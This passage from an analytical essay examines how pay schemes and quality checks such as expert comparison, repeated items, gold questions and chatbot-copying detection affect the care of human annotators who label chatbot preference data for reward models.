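| Request and coupon | 18% | 17% shorter, which could be chance |
| Request and norm | 10% | 48% longer |
| Request, coupon and norm | 18% | 47% longer |

The coupon brought in the most reviews but did not make them longer. The norm made them longer, and combining the two increased both number and length. Length seems to have mattered, because two research assistants who didn't know which message each customer had received generally rated longer reviews as more helpful. But the samples were small, with only 27 reviews from the plain request and 41 from the norm. The norm may also have attracted customers who write more anyway, rather than prompting people to write more. The results for a ¥5 coupon did not differ significantly from those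 for the ¥10 one.

In a second experiment, Burtch and colleagues asked about 1,200 workers on Mechanical Turk for feedback on a survey. Offering four cents raised the share who responded from 33% to 48%, again without making the responses longer. The norm made responses about 50% longer, though this time it hardly changed how many people responded. To test whether the messages changed how much people wrote, the researchers showed some workers both the offer of money and the norm, then reminded them of one or the other once they had agreed to respond. Those reminded of the money wrote about 22% less than those reminded of the norm, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

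Their third source was 90,764 Amazon reviews. After allowing for differences between reviewers and between products, reviews written in return for a discount were 6% shorter and had ratings 0.031 stars higher. This suggests that payment changes what people write as well as who writes, but the changes are small. The rating difference is less than a fifth of the 0.17 stars that Park and colleagues found among top-ranked reviewers.

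Khern-am-nuai, Kannan and Ghasemkhani found a clearer selection effect in *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform*, their study of the platform that began paying for reviews. Burtch and colleagues identify the platform as the electronics retailer Best Buy, which gave customers points worth about $0.50 for each review. A review needed at least 50 characters, or roughly ten words. According to a summary in *Text Performance on the Vine Stage*, a later study of Amazon, reviews of a given product became shorter and simpler once the rewards began. Existing reviewers wrote much as before, and most of the decline came from new reviewers attracted by the rewards. A piece rate could similarly lower average annotation quality by attracting people who plan to work fast, even if current annotators work as before.

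*Text Performance on the Vine Stage* itself reaches a more favourable conclusion about paid reviews. The researchers used software to measure how coherent 2.26 million Amazon reviews were and how much they said about product features. They then compared reviews from Amazon's Vine programme with ordinary ones, allowing for differences between reviewers and products. Vine reviews had about 8% more words about features than ordinary reviews of the same length. They were also more coherent, but only by about a tenth of the usual variation between reviews on one measure, and by far less on another.

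Findings on review length conflict. In the study's main sample, Vine reviews were 5% shorter than unpaid ones, but they were 13% longer when compared only with reviews from verified buyers. The study also found that reviews sellers had paid for were 41% longer, while Burtch and colleagues found that such reviews were 6% shorter. A commissioner therefore shouldn't rely on the length of annotators' explanations to measure their care.

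The researchers suggest that people who get a reward feel scrutinized and write accordingly. This might explain why Vine reviewers did well while Best Buy's newcomers did badly. Amazon had chosen the Vine reviewers, whereas Best Buy paid anyone who wrote ten words. Seller-paid reviews on Amazon were also more coherent and detailed, which fits what reviewers told Park and colleagues, that sellers approached people who had already written informative reviews.

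A randomized experiment in the same study suggests that the prospect of more free products isn't the whole explanation. Mechanical Turk workers earned $0.30 for watching a video about a product and were then invited to review it, with half offered another $0.50 for the review. Relative to their length, the paid reviews had about 5% more words about the product's features, and they were somewhat more coherent. However, only 58% of the 4,000 people recruited completed the experiment, so the paid and unpaid writers may have differed. For one of the two products, they differed in gender and education by more than chance would usually produce, although the researchers adjusted for this.

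Payment may also affect what people do once it stops. In *Financial Incentives Dampen Altruism in Online Prosocial Contributions*, Qiao, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that people who had earlier received rewards went on to write unpaid Amazon reviews that were shorter, more positive and less carefully worded than before. NUS Computing, the school in Singapore where Qiao works, adds that these people wrote fewer unpaid reviews, and that quality fell more among those who had received more rewards.

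*Incentive Provision and Pro-Social Behaviors*, an earlier version of the research, compared 4,118 frequently rewarded reviewers with similar people who had never disclosed a reward. After the rewards began, the first group used a less varied vocabulary in their unpaid reviews, but those reviews covered as wide a range of topics and readers found them no less helpful. The paper also reports that vocabulary was less varied in the paid reviews, giving the effect as −0.016. This seems to be an arithmetic error, because the two figures it adds come to −0.0016, which is close to zero.

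This finding matters less for annotators, who seldom do the same work for free later. It could still matter if a vendor introduces a bonus and then withdraws it, since annotators may take less care than they did before the bonus. In a follow-up, *Mitigating the Adverse Effect of Monetary Incentives on Voluntary Contributions Online* (2021), Qiao and colleagues tested whether setting goals or appealing to people's wish for a challenge could offset the harm from small payments. NUS Computing reports that combining either approach with money helped produce good reviews.

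A vendor could try the cheaper remedy that Burtch and colleagues tested, by telling annotators how many of their peers write a full explanation for each verdict. It should not tell them which answers their peers preferred, since that would encourage copying. Many vendors already give annotators a less helpful norm, the average time a task is supposed to take.

### More pay for the same task

Most annotators are doing a job, so experiments with paid online workers may be a better guide to their behaviour than experiments with shoppers. In 2009 Mason and Watts published two such experiments on Mechanical Turk. In one, workers put images in the right order for less than ten cents a task. Higher pay led them to complete more tasks, but not to do them better. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more. Mason and Watts suggest this is why the extra money didn't motivate them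 to try harder.

The other experiment varied what workers had to do to earn their pay in a task where they searched for words hidden in a grid of letters. Some earned a piece rate for each word they found. Others earned money only for completing a whole puzzle, which Mason and Watts call a quota. The quota produced better work for less money than the piece rate.

Annotators' quotas usually set a number of tasks or a maximum time. In the experiment, workers instead had to finish a hidden-word puzzle, which they couldn't fake because a program could check their answers. A vendor could set a similar quota by paying for a comparison only when the annotator has given a verdict, explained it and listed a source for each fact she checked. But she could still invent the explanation or get a chatbot to write it.

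Burtch and colleagues describe another experiment, by Horton and Chilton, in which the pay for each extra task declined. Workers clicked on rectangles in a set order and earned $0.29 for five tasks or $0.82 for 25, so the first five tasks paid nearly six cents each and the next 20 less than three. Workers did more when the pay was higher. A declining rate might suit preference data, because it gives the fastest annotators less reason to supply a large share of the labels. A limit on how many labels each person contributes would do the same without cutting anyone's rate.

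Mason and Watts found that more pay didn't improve quality, but it did in the video experiment in *Text Performance on the Vine Stage*. One possible reason is that Mason and Watts's participants, who sorted images, all earned something for the task, whereas the control group in the video experiment earned nothing for the review. Going from no pay to some pay may change how people see a task in a way that a raise doesn't. The tasks also differed, since a review can always be more detailed but images are either in the right order or not.

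None of these experiments tested people comparing chatbot answers, and all of them involved small sums for short tasks, so they can't show whether an annotator would judge better at $50 an hour than at $15. A higher rate may improve data by attracting people who know more about the subject, even if it doesn't make anyone work harder. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and above for professionals who train models. A laboratory that needs doctors to judge medical answers has to pay enough for doctors to apply, but shouldn't assume that doubling their pay after they accept will make their labels more accurate. However, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that bonuses tied to measured quality improve some kinds of work.

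### Hourly pay, hybrids and limits

Under hourly pay, an annotator gains nothing by rushing but may gain by working slowly. At $15 an hour, 1,000 comparisons cost $3,000 if each takes 12 minutes and $5,000 if each takes 20. The annotator may spend some of the extra time checking facts and some looking at a phone, and both are paid at the same rate. Vendors therefore combine hourly pay with targets, bonuses and limits, each of which can cause its own problems.

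| Pay arrangement | Distortion it invites |
|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Working slowly or reporting idle time as work |
| Piece rate | Rushing and choosing tasks that are quick to finish |
| Hourly pay with a small bonus for each task | The same as a piece rate, but weaker |
| Cap on paid minutes per task | Rushing or skipping any task that takes longer |
| Minimum number of tasks per day | Rushing to reach the number, then easing off |
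| Bonus for reaching a weekly number of hours | Working when tired, or stretching tasks to fill the time |

A piece rate affects which tasks annotators do and how well they do them. If one comparison takes six minutes and another takes 18, and both pay $3, annotators earn $30 an hour on the short one and $10 on the long one. Annotators who can choose will skip the long one, leaving the laboratory with too few labels on difficult questions. A vendor can pay more for difficult tasks, but someone then has to judge how difficult each task is, and annotators may dispute those judgments.

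A cap on paid time turns hourly pay into a piece rate for long tasks. At $15 an hour with a five-minute cap, no task can pay more than $1.25. An annotator who spends ten minutes on a task earns $7.50 an hour, and she can double that rate by stopping after five.

Using the average time as the cap makes this worse. Suppose five comparisons need 6, 8, 12, 14 and 20 minutes of careful work. The average is 12 minutes, but a 12-minute cap is too short for two of the five, even though the estimate of the average is exactly right. These will tend to be the difficult tasks, for which a laboratory most needs human judgment.

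A daily minimum is a little more flexible because annotators can save time on easy tasks and spend it on hard ones. A quota of 40 comparisons in an eight-hour day allows 12 minutes for each. But if ten comparisons need 20 minutes each, only about nine minutes remain for each of the others. A run of hard tasks can therefore make an annotator less careful on easy ones, and checking only the easy ones would not reveal the cause.

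### Mercor's advice and workers' experience

In a guide for AI developers, the vendor Mercor recommends hourly pay over piece rates, at least at the start of a project. Mercor argues that piece rates encourage annotators to take shortcuts and choose easy tasks. They also slow a project down, because instructions keep changing and each change can alter how long a task takes. If a new instruction lengthens the careful comparison in the earlier example from 12 minutes to 18, the $3 rate falls from $15 an hour to $10 until someone renegotiates it. Agreeing on the initial rate can take weeks. Mercor grants that piece rates give vendors a reason to work efficiently and tell buyers exactly what each label will cost.

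Mercor has a financial interest in this advice because it charges a fixed percentage of what annotators earn, so it makes more money when they work longer or charge more. If its fee were 30%, the 1,000 comparisons would earn it $900 at 12 minutes each and $1,500 at 20 minutes each. The guide acknowledges part of this problem, warning that vendors paid this way may recommend people who are more qualified than the job requires. It also acknowledges that annotators on hourly pay have no reason to be efficient, and suggests tracking their time and dealing with obvious outliers. It recommends hiring experts because they are supposedly less likely to cheat for a little more money, but gives no evidence for this.

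In the worker survey by Communications Workers of America, the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity, cited earlier, about 69% of respondents had to meet average estimated times. More than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short, and 33% said they did so frequently every week. If those tasks are harder than the rest, the survey suggests that time limits affect which answers get labeled as well as how carefully people label them.

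In interviews, a worker at the vendor Telus said a reviewer might have five minutes to check a three-hour video, and would still be paid for five if she took ten. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said some tasks expired after an hour and paid nothing if unfinished. On another project, workers had two hours to make a chatbot fail and earned nothing if it didn't. An expiring task is harsher than a cap on paid time, because an annotator 55 minutes into an hour-long task could lose all the pay for it by checking one more fact.

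Mercor's guide covers hours worked, but a worker's effective hourly pay also depends on hours spent waiting. Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone who works the survey's median of 29 paid hours at its median wage of $15 earns $435 a week. If she also waits eight hours unpaid, her pay averages $11.76 an hour.

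Unpaid waiting can undermine hourly pay as a safeguard for quality. An annotator who expects to run out of tasks has a reason to work slowly, because her pay stops when she finishes. A vendor that tracks her speed may conclude that she is lazy and impose a cap. Paying her for the wait would instead remove her reason to go slowly. Under a piece rate, a shortage of tasks gives workers a reason to take the best-paying ones first. One Mechanical Turk worker told researchers that good jobs disappear quickly and that workers sometimes get up at three in the morning to take them.

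Work can also stop without warning. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. The former Outlier worker was suspended for three months before a manager restored the account, and suspected that an automated system had flagged it without good reason. Hourly pay doesn't prevent this kind of loss, as Katya, the writer, found when her first Mercor project stopped after two days. Mercor recommends hiring annotators as contractors because project lengths are unpredictable, but this leaves the annotators with much of the risk of a cancelled project.

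Job insecurity may affect the labels too. One contractor on a Google project recalled a manager saying "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". An annotator who expects her project to end next week also has less to lose from careless work, so a vendor can't rely on the threat of dismissal to keep her careful.

The survey's organizers also had an interest in the results because they campaign for better conditions in this industry. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks between April and July 2025. The 160 respondents chose to take part, and workers with complaints were probably more likely to do so, much as unhappy employees were more likely to volunteer a rating in Marinescu and colleagues' experiment. The percentages therefore can't serve as estimates for American data workers in general. The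 interviews are better evidence that particular practices exist than of how common they are.

Still, Mercor, which profits from hourly billing, and the workers' union campaign, which has different aims, agree on the main problem, which is that pressure to finish quickly leads people to cut corners. Mercor's guide also concedes that a cap on paid time discourages annotators from taking on complex tasks. Neither Mercor nor the campaign measured label quality, so their agreement is some evidence that time pressure lowers quality, but not of how much.

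### Setting the numbers

Hourly pay is the safer choice at the start of a project, when nobody yet knows how long a careful judgment takes. The vendor can use the first weeks to find out. It should time annotators on each type of task, make sure they know that working slowly won't count against them, and look at the slowest tasks as well as the average. It should also pay for training, qualifying tests and any waiting it requires, so that annotators earn the advertised rate.

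If the instructions stop changing and the laboratory wants predictable costs, it can then switch to a piece rate based on those times. At a target of $20 an hour, a type of task that takes 12 minutes to do carefully should pay $4, and one that takes 18 should pay $6. This gives raters less reason to avoid long tasks, but they can still gain by rushing. A rater who finished the 12-minute task in four minutes would earn $60 an hour, so the piece rate makes sense only if the vendor can detect careless work. If it can't, the laboratory is better off paying by the hour and accepting some slow work, because it can at least see the extra hours on the bill.

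Under either system, time records are useful for deciding whose work to check more closely. If others take 12 minutes, an annotator who takes four may be guessing or may know the subject well, and one who takes 25 may be idle or may be the only person checking the sources. If a vendor pays or dismisses people based on these times, they will learn to produce normal-looking times, and the records will become much less useful for finding annotators who work unusually fast or slowly.

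## Checking annotators when there is no right answer

Paying by the piece is safe only if the vendor can spot careless work. When annotators mark which photos contain a cat, a supervisor can easily check their work by looking at the photos. Checking is much harder when they choose between two chatbot answers, because a careful annotator and one who picks at random can both choose the less popular answer.

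### Why a dissenting label proves little

In the earlier example, 73 of 100 careful people prefer answer A. Suppose annotators have a commitment level η of 0.8, meaning they judge 80% of items with care and answer the rest at random. Out of 1,000 labels on such pairs, careful judgment produces 216 votes for B and random answers produce 100. A vendor that rejected every vote for B would therefore discard about two careful labels for each random one, and would still keep the 100 random votes for A.

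Substantial disagreement among annotators is normal. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators gave each item one of four possible labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. *SocialArena* reasonably treats this as a sign of consistency, since random guessing would produce full agreement only 6% of the time. But on more than half the items, one annotator disagreed with the other two, and the labels alone can't show whether she was careless.

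We may learn a little more from how annotators read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, which fits the idea that care produces agreement. But annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed more often. Going back and forth takes effort, so these annotators were probably torn and could have chosen either answer.

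The commitment model of Liu and colleagues gives a checker something definite to estimate, but it simplifies how annotators behave. It assigns each annotator a single η for every item, although people surely take less care over long or dull ones. It also treats carelessness as a coin toss, which is rarely accurate, since someone in a hurry is more likely to pick the longer answer every time. The model is still useful for estimating how much checking a vendor would need to do under fairly favorable assumptions.

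### Comparing with an expert

The obvious check is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs and count how often the annotator agrees. When the annotator answers at random, she agrees with the expert half the time. When she judges with care, agreement depends on how alike their preferences are. Liu and colleagues measure this with a number c, which for a single pair is

c = 4 × (p − ½) × (e − ½)

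where p is the chance that a careful annotator picks A and e is the chance that the expert does. If both are certain to pick the same answer, c is 1. If either of them is evenly torn, it is 0, and if they lean opposite ways it is negative. Averaging c over all the pairs gives

share of agreements = (1 + cη) / 2

If the annotator and the expert each have a 77% chance of picking A, then c is about 0.3, and even a perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert only 65% of the time. Someone who clicks at random agrees 50% of the time, just 15 percentage points less. An annotator with an η of 0.95 agrees 64.25% of the time, and one with an η of 0.80 agrees 62%.

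How many pairs would the expert have to judge to tell those two apart? Suppose the vendor wants a test that passes at most 5% of annotators with an η of 0.80 and at least 80% of those with an η of 0.95. If their expected match rates are q₀ and q₁, the usual approximation is

n = [(1.645 × √(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 0.842 × √(q₁(1 − q₁))) / (q₁ − q₀)]²

With rates of 62% and 64.25%, n is about 2,850 pairs. At 12 minutes a pair, the expert would need 570 hours to check one annotator.

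Liu and colleagues' own estimates are lower. They calculate that a checker would need to inspect 100 to 500 items per annotator on three public preference datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra), and far fewer on a fourth, Skywork, because most of its pairs have a clear winner. These figures are minimums, because they assume that the checker knows what share of people would prefer each answer, which no expert does, and that the good annotators are perfectly careful. Liu and colleagues think even this much checking is impractical. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week and an expert has to review a few hundred of them, the company could hire the expert to do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to check the expert. Many annotators also produce too little work for such a check. The median annotator in Meta's project completed 26 conversations.

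A bigger sample wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that nobody knows c for a particular annotator. An agreement rate of 62% could come from someone with an η of 0.80 whose tastes match the expert's as well as most people's do, or from a perfectly careful annotator whose c is 0.24 instead of 0.3. The check can't distinguish slightly unusual taste from carelessness.

OpenAI used a check of this kind when it hired annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), it "soft" rejected annotators who agreed with the project's researchers less than 75% of the time. On pairs with a c below 0.5, even a perfectly careful annotator would usually score below 75%. The researchers openly wanted the model to reflect their own preferences, and like-minded annotators are better for that purpose. The same rule would defeat the purpose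 of a project meant to find out what the public prefers, because it would exclude people for disagreeing with the researchers.

Comparing annotators with one another is cheaper, but it gives them a reason to guess what everyone else will say. On the pair that splits 73 to 27 in favor of A, an annotator who prefers B will match a careful colleague 27% of the time if she reports B and 73% of the time if she reports A. She can work this out without seeing her colleagues' labels. If everyone learns to do this, all the labels will favor A, and a reward model trained on them will learn a gap far larger than the true one. Low agreement is therefore a poor reason to reject an annotator's work, though it does justify reading some of it.

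### Asking the same question twice

As an alternative to expert labels, Liu and colleagues propose a self-consistency check. The vendor quietly repeats some items in an annotator's queue and counts how often her two labels match. Her tastes don't affect the result because both labels reflect them.

If she answers an item at random, the two labels match half the time. If she judges it with care, they should nearly always match, but she may waver on a close call. Liu and colleagues call this wavering δ and set the chance of a match at 1 − δ/2. Combining the two cases gives

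share of matches = ½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

With a δ of 0.1, an annotator with an η of 0.80 should give the same answer to a repeated item 86% of the time, and one with an η of 0.95 should do so 92.75% of the time. This gap is three times as wide as in the expert comparison, and the same formula for n gives about 137 repeated items. To pass, an annotator needs about 125 matches out of 137. A careful annotator can expect 127, so one in five careful annotators will fail by chance. Reducing the rates of failing careful annotators and passing careless ones to 5% each would take about 220 repeats.

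These numbers depend heavily on δ, and the little evidence available suggests that 0.1 is optimistic. The 68% match rate for repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a δ of 0.64 if every participant was perfectly careful, and the vendor would then need about 1,900 repeats instead of 137. That δ is probably too high, because participants could call a pair about even the second time, which counted as a mismatch. It also comes from only ten participants. A vendor should measure δ on a few annotators it trusts before deciding how many repeats to buy.

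The number of repeats needed also depends on whether an annotator who neglects an item the first time will neglect it again. Liu and colleagues assume she will. If her attention instead varies independently of the item, careless annotators contradict themselves more often, and about 60 repeats would be enough with a δ of 0.1.

A more serious problem is that an annotator can be consistent for the wrong reasons. If the one with an η of 0.80 remembers half of her first answers and repeats them, her match rate rises from 86% to 93%, the same as the careful annotator's. Leaving days between the two showings helps. An annotator who always clicks on the left will match herself every time if the answers stay in the same order, but never if the software swaps them on the second showing. Neither method catches someone who always picks the longer answer. Her match rate is 100%, higher than almost any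 careful annotator's, and her labels train the reward model to favor longer answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out another kind of consistent mistake. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may apply her own reading consistently and give the same answer whenever an item is repeated. The commissioner can discover the difference only by other means, such as asking annotators how they understood the instructions.

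Some diligent annotators also fail repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at cases in PRISM where an annotator scored the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 25 of the 44 cases, they judged that the content gave no basis for a preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100, and none of those scores is clearly careless. Inconsistency also persisted among people who passed attention checks. A vendor should therefore repeat items that people could reasonably have a view about, and leave out greetings.

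Rewording an item before repeating it makes the check more demanding. An exact repeat would miss errors caused by wording, because an annotator who reacts to the wording will react the same way both times. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, one annotator gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Among all the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

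Removing the annotators who fail can also change the overall ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would make the data stricter. That may be an improvement if those annotators were missing real dangers, but the consistency scores can't show whether it is. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and personality barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a vendor can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular type of person.

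### Questions with known answers

Gold questions are items with a known or near-certain answer, mixed in with the ordinary ones. If every careful annotator would get them right, the expected share of correct answers is (1 + η)/2, because an annotator who guesses is right half the time. That share is 90% when η is 0.80 and 97.5% when η is 0.95, and about 70 questions would be enough to distinguish the two.

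| Check | Match rate at η = 0.80 | Match rate at η = 0.95 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert comparison, c = 0.3 | 62.0% | 64.3% | About 2,850 |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.64 | 64.4% | 67.1% | About 1,900 |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.1 | 86.0% | 92.8% | About 137 |
| Gold questions with certain answers | 90.0% | 97.5% | About 70 |

Someone first has to find pairs whose correct answer is certain. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, suggest using an existing reward model to predict what share of people would prefer each response. The commissioner keeps the pairs for which the prediction is furthest from an even split. On most of the six datasets they tested, in the tenth of pairs with the most lopsided predictions, the model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. They suggest having human experts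 remove the remaining mistakes, and using between a few tens of questions and a hundred.

The alternative is to choose test questions based on human agreement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which had annotators match interview quotes to labels, took four test questions from items on which an earlier round of annotators had strongly agreed. This requires paying for the earlier round, but the answers don't depend on a reward model.

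Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their gold questions on 90 annotators from Prolific. Each annotator saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 annotators, the gold questions looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same gold questions with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. The researchers then compared how well those who passed and those who failed the gold questions did on the seven ordinary pairs.

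| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Obvious instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Hidden questions separated good annotators from bad ones slightly better. This makes sense, because a person can follow an instruction to click on the second response without reading either response properly. But the difference between the two gaps is 4.1 points, or about a third of one question per person, and with 45 people in each group it could easily be chance. The experiment also doesn't show that hidden questions made anyone more careful, as Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest they might. The gaps measure how well each kind of question sorted people. To test whether hidden questions increased effort, we would need to compare the average accuracy of everyone in the two groups.

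Two gold questions will remove many of the annotators who click at random, but most of the moderately careless ones will get through. Under the commitment model, someone who guesses on everything passes both questions a quarter of the time. An annotator with an η of 0.80 passes both 81% of the time, and one with an η of 0.95 does so 95% of the time.

Moderately careless annotators may be even harder to catch than that, because gold questions are easy by design. Liu, Cai and colleagues want gold questions to have certain answers and also to resemble ordinary ones, but ordinary preference questions are often close calls. They also describe a second model of carelessness, in which a hasty annotator underestimates the gap in quality between two answers. If she perceives half the true gap, then when the true gap is 1 she picks the better answer 62% of the time, the same rate as an annotator who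 flips a coin on half the items. But the reward model gave the better answer in the Prolific gold questions a probability above 99.99% of being preferred, which means a gap of more than 9. At that gap, the hasty annotator is right 99% of the time and the coin-flipper only 75%. If haste mostly spoils judgment on close calls, an annotator can pass every gold question while doing poor work on the pairs that a laboratory most needs people for.

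Annotators can also learn to recognize gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that a small pool is a problem because the questions repeat and workers flag them. If a project has 20 gold questions and makes one task in ten a gold question, an annotator will have seen the whole pool after about 200 tasks. She can then answer any familiar question with care, knowing it is a test, and rush through the rest. A list shared in a chat group would let her do this from the start, and tying a bonus to the gold questions makes such a list more valuable.

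Adding new gold questions regularly is the main defence against leaked questions, and it also helps detect them. If annotators do much better on the old gold questions than on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. Repeating some ordinary items, as the self-consistency check already does, means annotators can't be sure that a familiar question is a test.

Using a reward model to select the gold questions creates a different risk, because annotators then have to agree with the reward model to pass. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reward model Liu, Cai and colleagues used got only 42.1% of the hard items right on RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models can judge substance when style differs. Guessing would have got 50%, so style seems to have misled it more often than not on those items. If a few such pairs reached the gold set, annotators who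 looked past the style would be marked wrong on them. In the 70-question test, an annotator needs about 68 right to pass, so three faulty gold answers would fail someone who never makes a mistake.

The reward model can then influence its successor. In the large-scale stage of their project, Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept a pair without further review whenever its existing label agreed with their best reward model so far, and had chatbots relabel only the mismatches. This saved much work, and the resulting reward models did well on benchmarks. But a project that chose both its annotators and its labels by their agreement with a reward model would have excellent quality figures while mostly collecting confirmation of what that model had already predicted.

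### When a chatbot does the work

An annotator can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. She would probably do well on all three checks, since a good chatbot is fairly consistent, gets easy pairs right, and may agree with experts more than an honest annotator does. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 crowd workers classify texts that researchers and chatbots had also classified. On both easy and hard tasks, the chatbots agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the crowd workers agreed with the researchers less often. Those tasks had clearer answers than preference questions do, but a vendor that scored annotators on such tasks by their agreement with experts would rank the cheat above many honest annotators.

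Some annotators are certainly using AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for it. It is harder to say how common the practice is. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by chatbots. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who may have run more studies or may be better at noticing. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used chatbots to produce text, and a later study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted to using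 them for open-ended questions.

All these figures are for writing tasks. The share might well be higher for preference labels, because copying a chatbot's choice between two answers saves an annotator a lot of reading and leaves less evidence, but nobody seems to have measured it. The researchers in the survey usually recognized chatbot text by its style or by how fast the worker had finished. A preference label contains no prose to examine, and a worker can wait a few minutes before clicking. Written explanations give a checker something to read, but Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from chatbot-assisted ones. A vendor that dismisses annotators because their prose sounds artificial will therefore dismiss some who wrote it themselves.

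*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that needs nothing from annotators except their clicks. The commissioner has a chatbot label the same pairs and groups the pairs by the chatbot's label. Within each group, the commissioner compares how often an annotator's choice matches a colleague's on the same pair with how often their choices would match if each were judging a different pair.

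Suppose the colleague chose A for 70% of the pairs where the chatbot chose A. An annotator who copies the chatbot chooses A for all of them, so she matches him 70% of the time whether their answers are compared on the same pair or on different pairs, and her score is zero. If she judges for herself and also chooses A 70% of the time, the two would match by chance 58% of the time on different pairs. On the same pair they might match 66% of the time, because both noticed when the chatbot had missed something. The extra eight points reflect human judgment that the chatbot's label doesn't contain.

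Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons from Prolific workers and experts. Nobody knew which of the real annotators had cheated, so the team replaced some of them with simulated cheats. Some copied the chatbot GPT-4, some answered at random, and some gave the dataset's most common label nine times out of ten. The new score ranked a genuine annotator above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% for counting agreements and 50% for chance. With some mixtures of cheats, counting agreements did worse than chance, ranking cheats above genuine annotators.

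The cheats invented for the test are probably easier to catch than real ones. The method works best when the commissioner uses the same chatbot as the cheat, and it can't reliably catch an annotator who forms her own view and then blends it with the chatbot's. Some of the real annotators scored below the average invented cheat, perhaps because they had harder pairs or because they were cheating too. The chatbots in the test are now several generations old, and as chatbots get better at predicting what people prefer, the score will have less distinctly human judgment to detect. A low score is a good reason to talk to an annotator or watch her work, but it is too weak as evidence to justify firing her.

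Banning chatbots, as NVIDIA did, may also make the labels worse. Liu, Zeng and colleagues let their annotators use search engines and chatbots to check facts and run code, as long as the final judgment was their own. They compared three ways for people to screen training pairs. When people saw only the conversation and the two answers, screening raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, the gain was 1.1 points, and with the tools as well it was 3.2. The 0.4-point gain could be noise, since the three batches of data already differed by up to 0.6 points, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that. Benchmarks partly test factual and coding accuracy, where tools help most, so the result is weaker evidence about questions of taste.

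A laboratory could keep some of the benefit by having annotators record a verdict both before and after they use the chatbot. It would then know how often the chatbot changed their minds, and on which kinds of question. It could use the second verdict for matters of fact and the first for matters of taste.

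## Tying bonuses and penalties to the checks

A check gives an annotator little reason to be careful unless something she wants, usually money or more work, depends on the result. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The laboratory or vendor (the principal) wants careful labels but sees only a noisy sign of how careful the annotator (the agent) was, and being careful takes her time and concentration.

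Liu and colleagues extend their commitment model to this problem. The company announces how pay will depend on the check, and the annotator then chooses her commitment level η. She weighs her pay against her effort, and each further increase in care takes at least as much effort as the one before. If the company could see η, it would name the level it wanted and pay a fixed sum for it. Liu and colleagues use this ideal as a benchmark and ask how far short of it a company falls when it can check only n items.

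Two simple rules can each add a bonus to base pay, which the annotator gets whatever the check shows. A threshold bonus adds a fixed sum if enough of the n items pass. A linear bonus adds the same amount for every item that passes.

### Why annotators ease off towards a threshold

Suppose a vendor repeats 100 items and pays a bonus to anyone who gives the same answer both times on at least 90 of them. If careful annotators rarely waver (a δ of 0.1), that pass mark corresponds to an η of about 0.89. An annotator with an η of 0.95 would pass 89% of the time.

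Suppose the vendor repeats 1,000 items and keeps the pass mark at 90%. The same annotator is almost certain to pass. She can let her η slip to 0.93 and still pass 99% of the time, and with 10,000 repeated items she can let it slip to 0.90. She needs a smaller safety margin as the check becomes more precise, so her care falls towards the pass mark. According to Liu, Cai and colleagues, this is why ordinary statistical reasoning, which treats her care as fixed, overstates how well threshold bonuses work.

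The vendor can raise the pass mark to get the care it wants, but then more careful annotators will miss the bonus through bad luck. People who dislike uncertain pay want compensation for that risk, and in the model this compensation accounts for most of the company's shortfall. The shortfall shrinks at these rates:

threshold bonus: of order 1/√(I × n × log n)

linear bonus: of order 1/(I × n)

Here n is the number of checked items and I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one checked item reveals about η. For both repeated items and expert comparisons,

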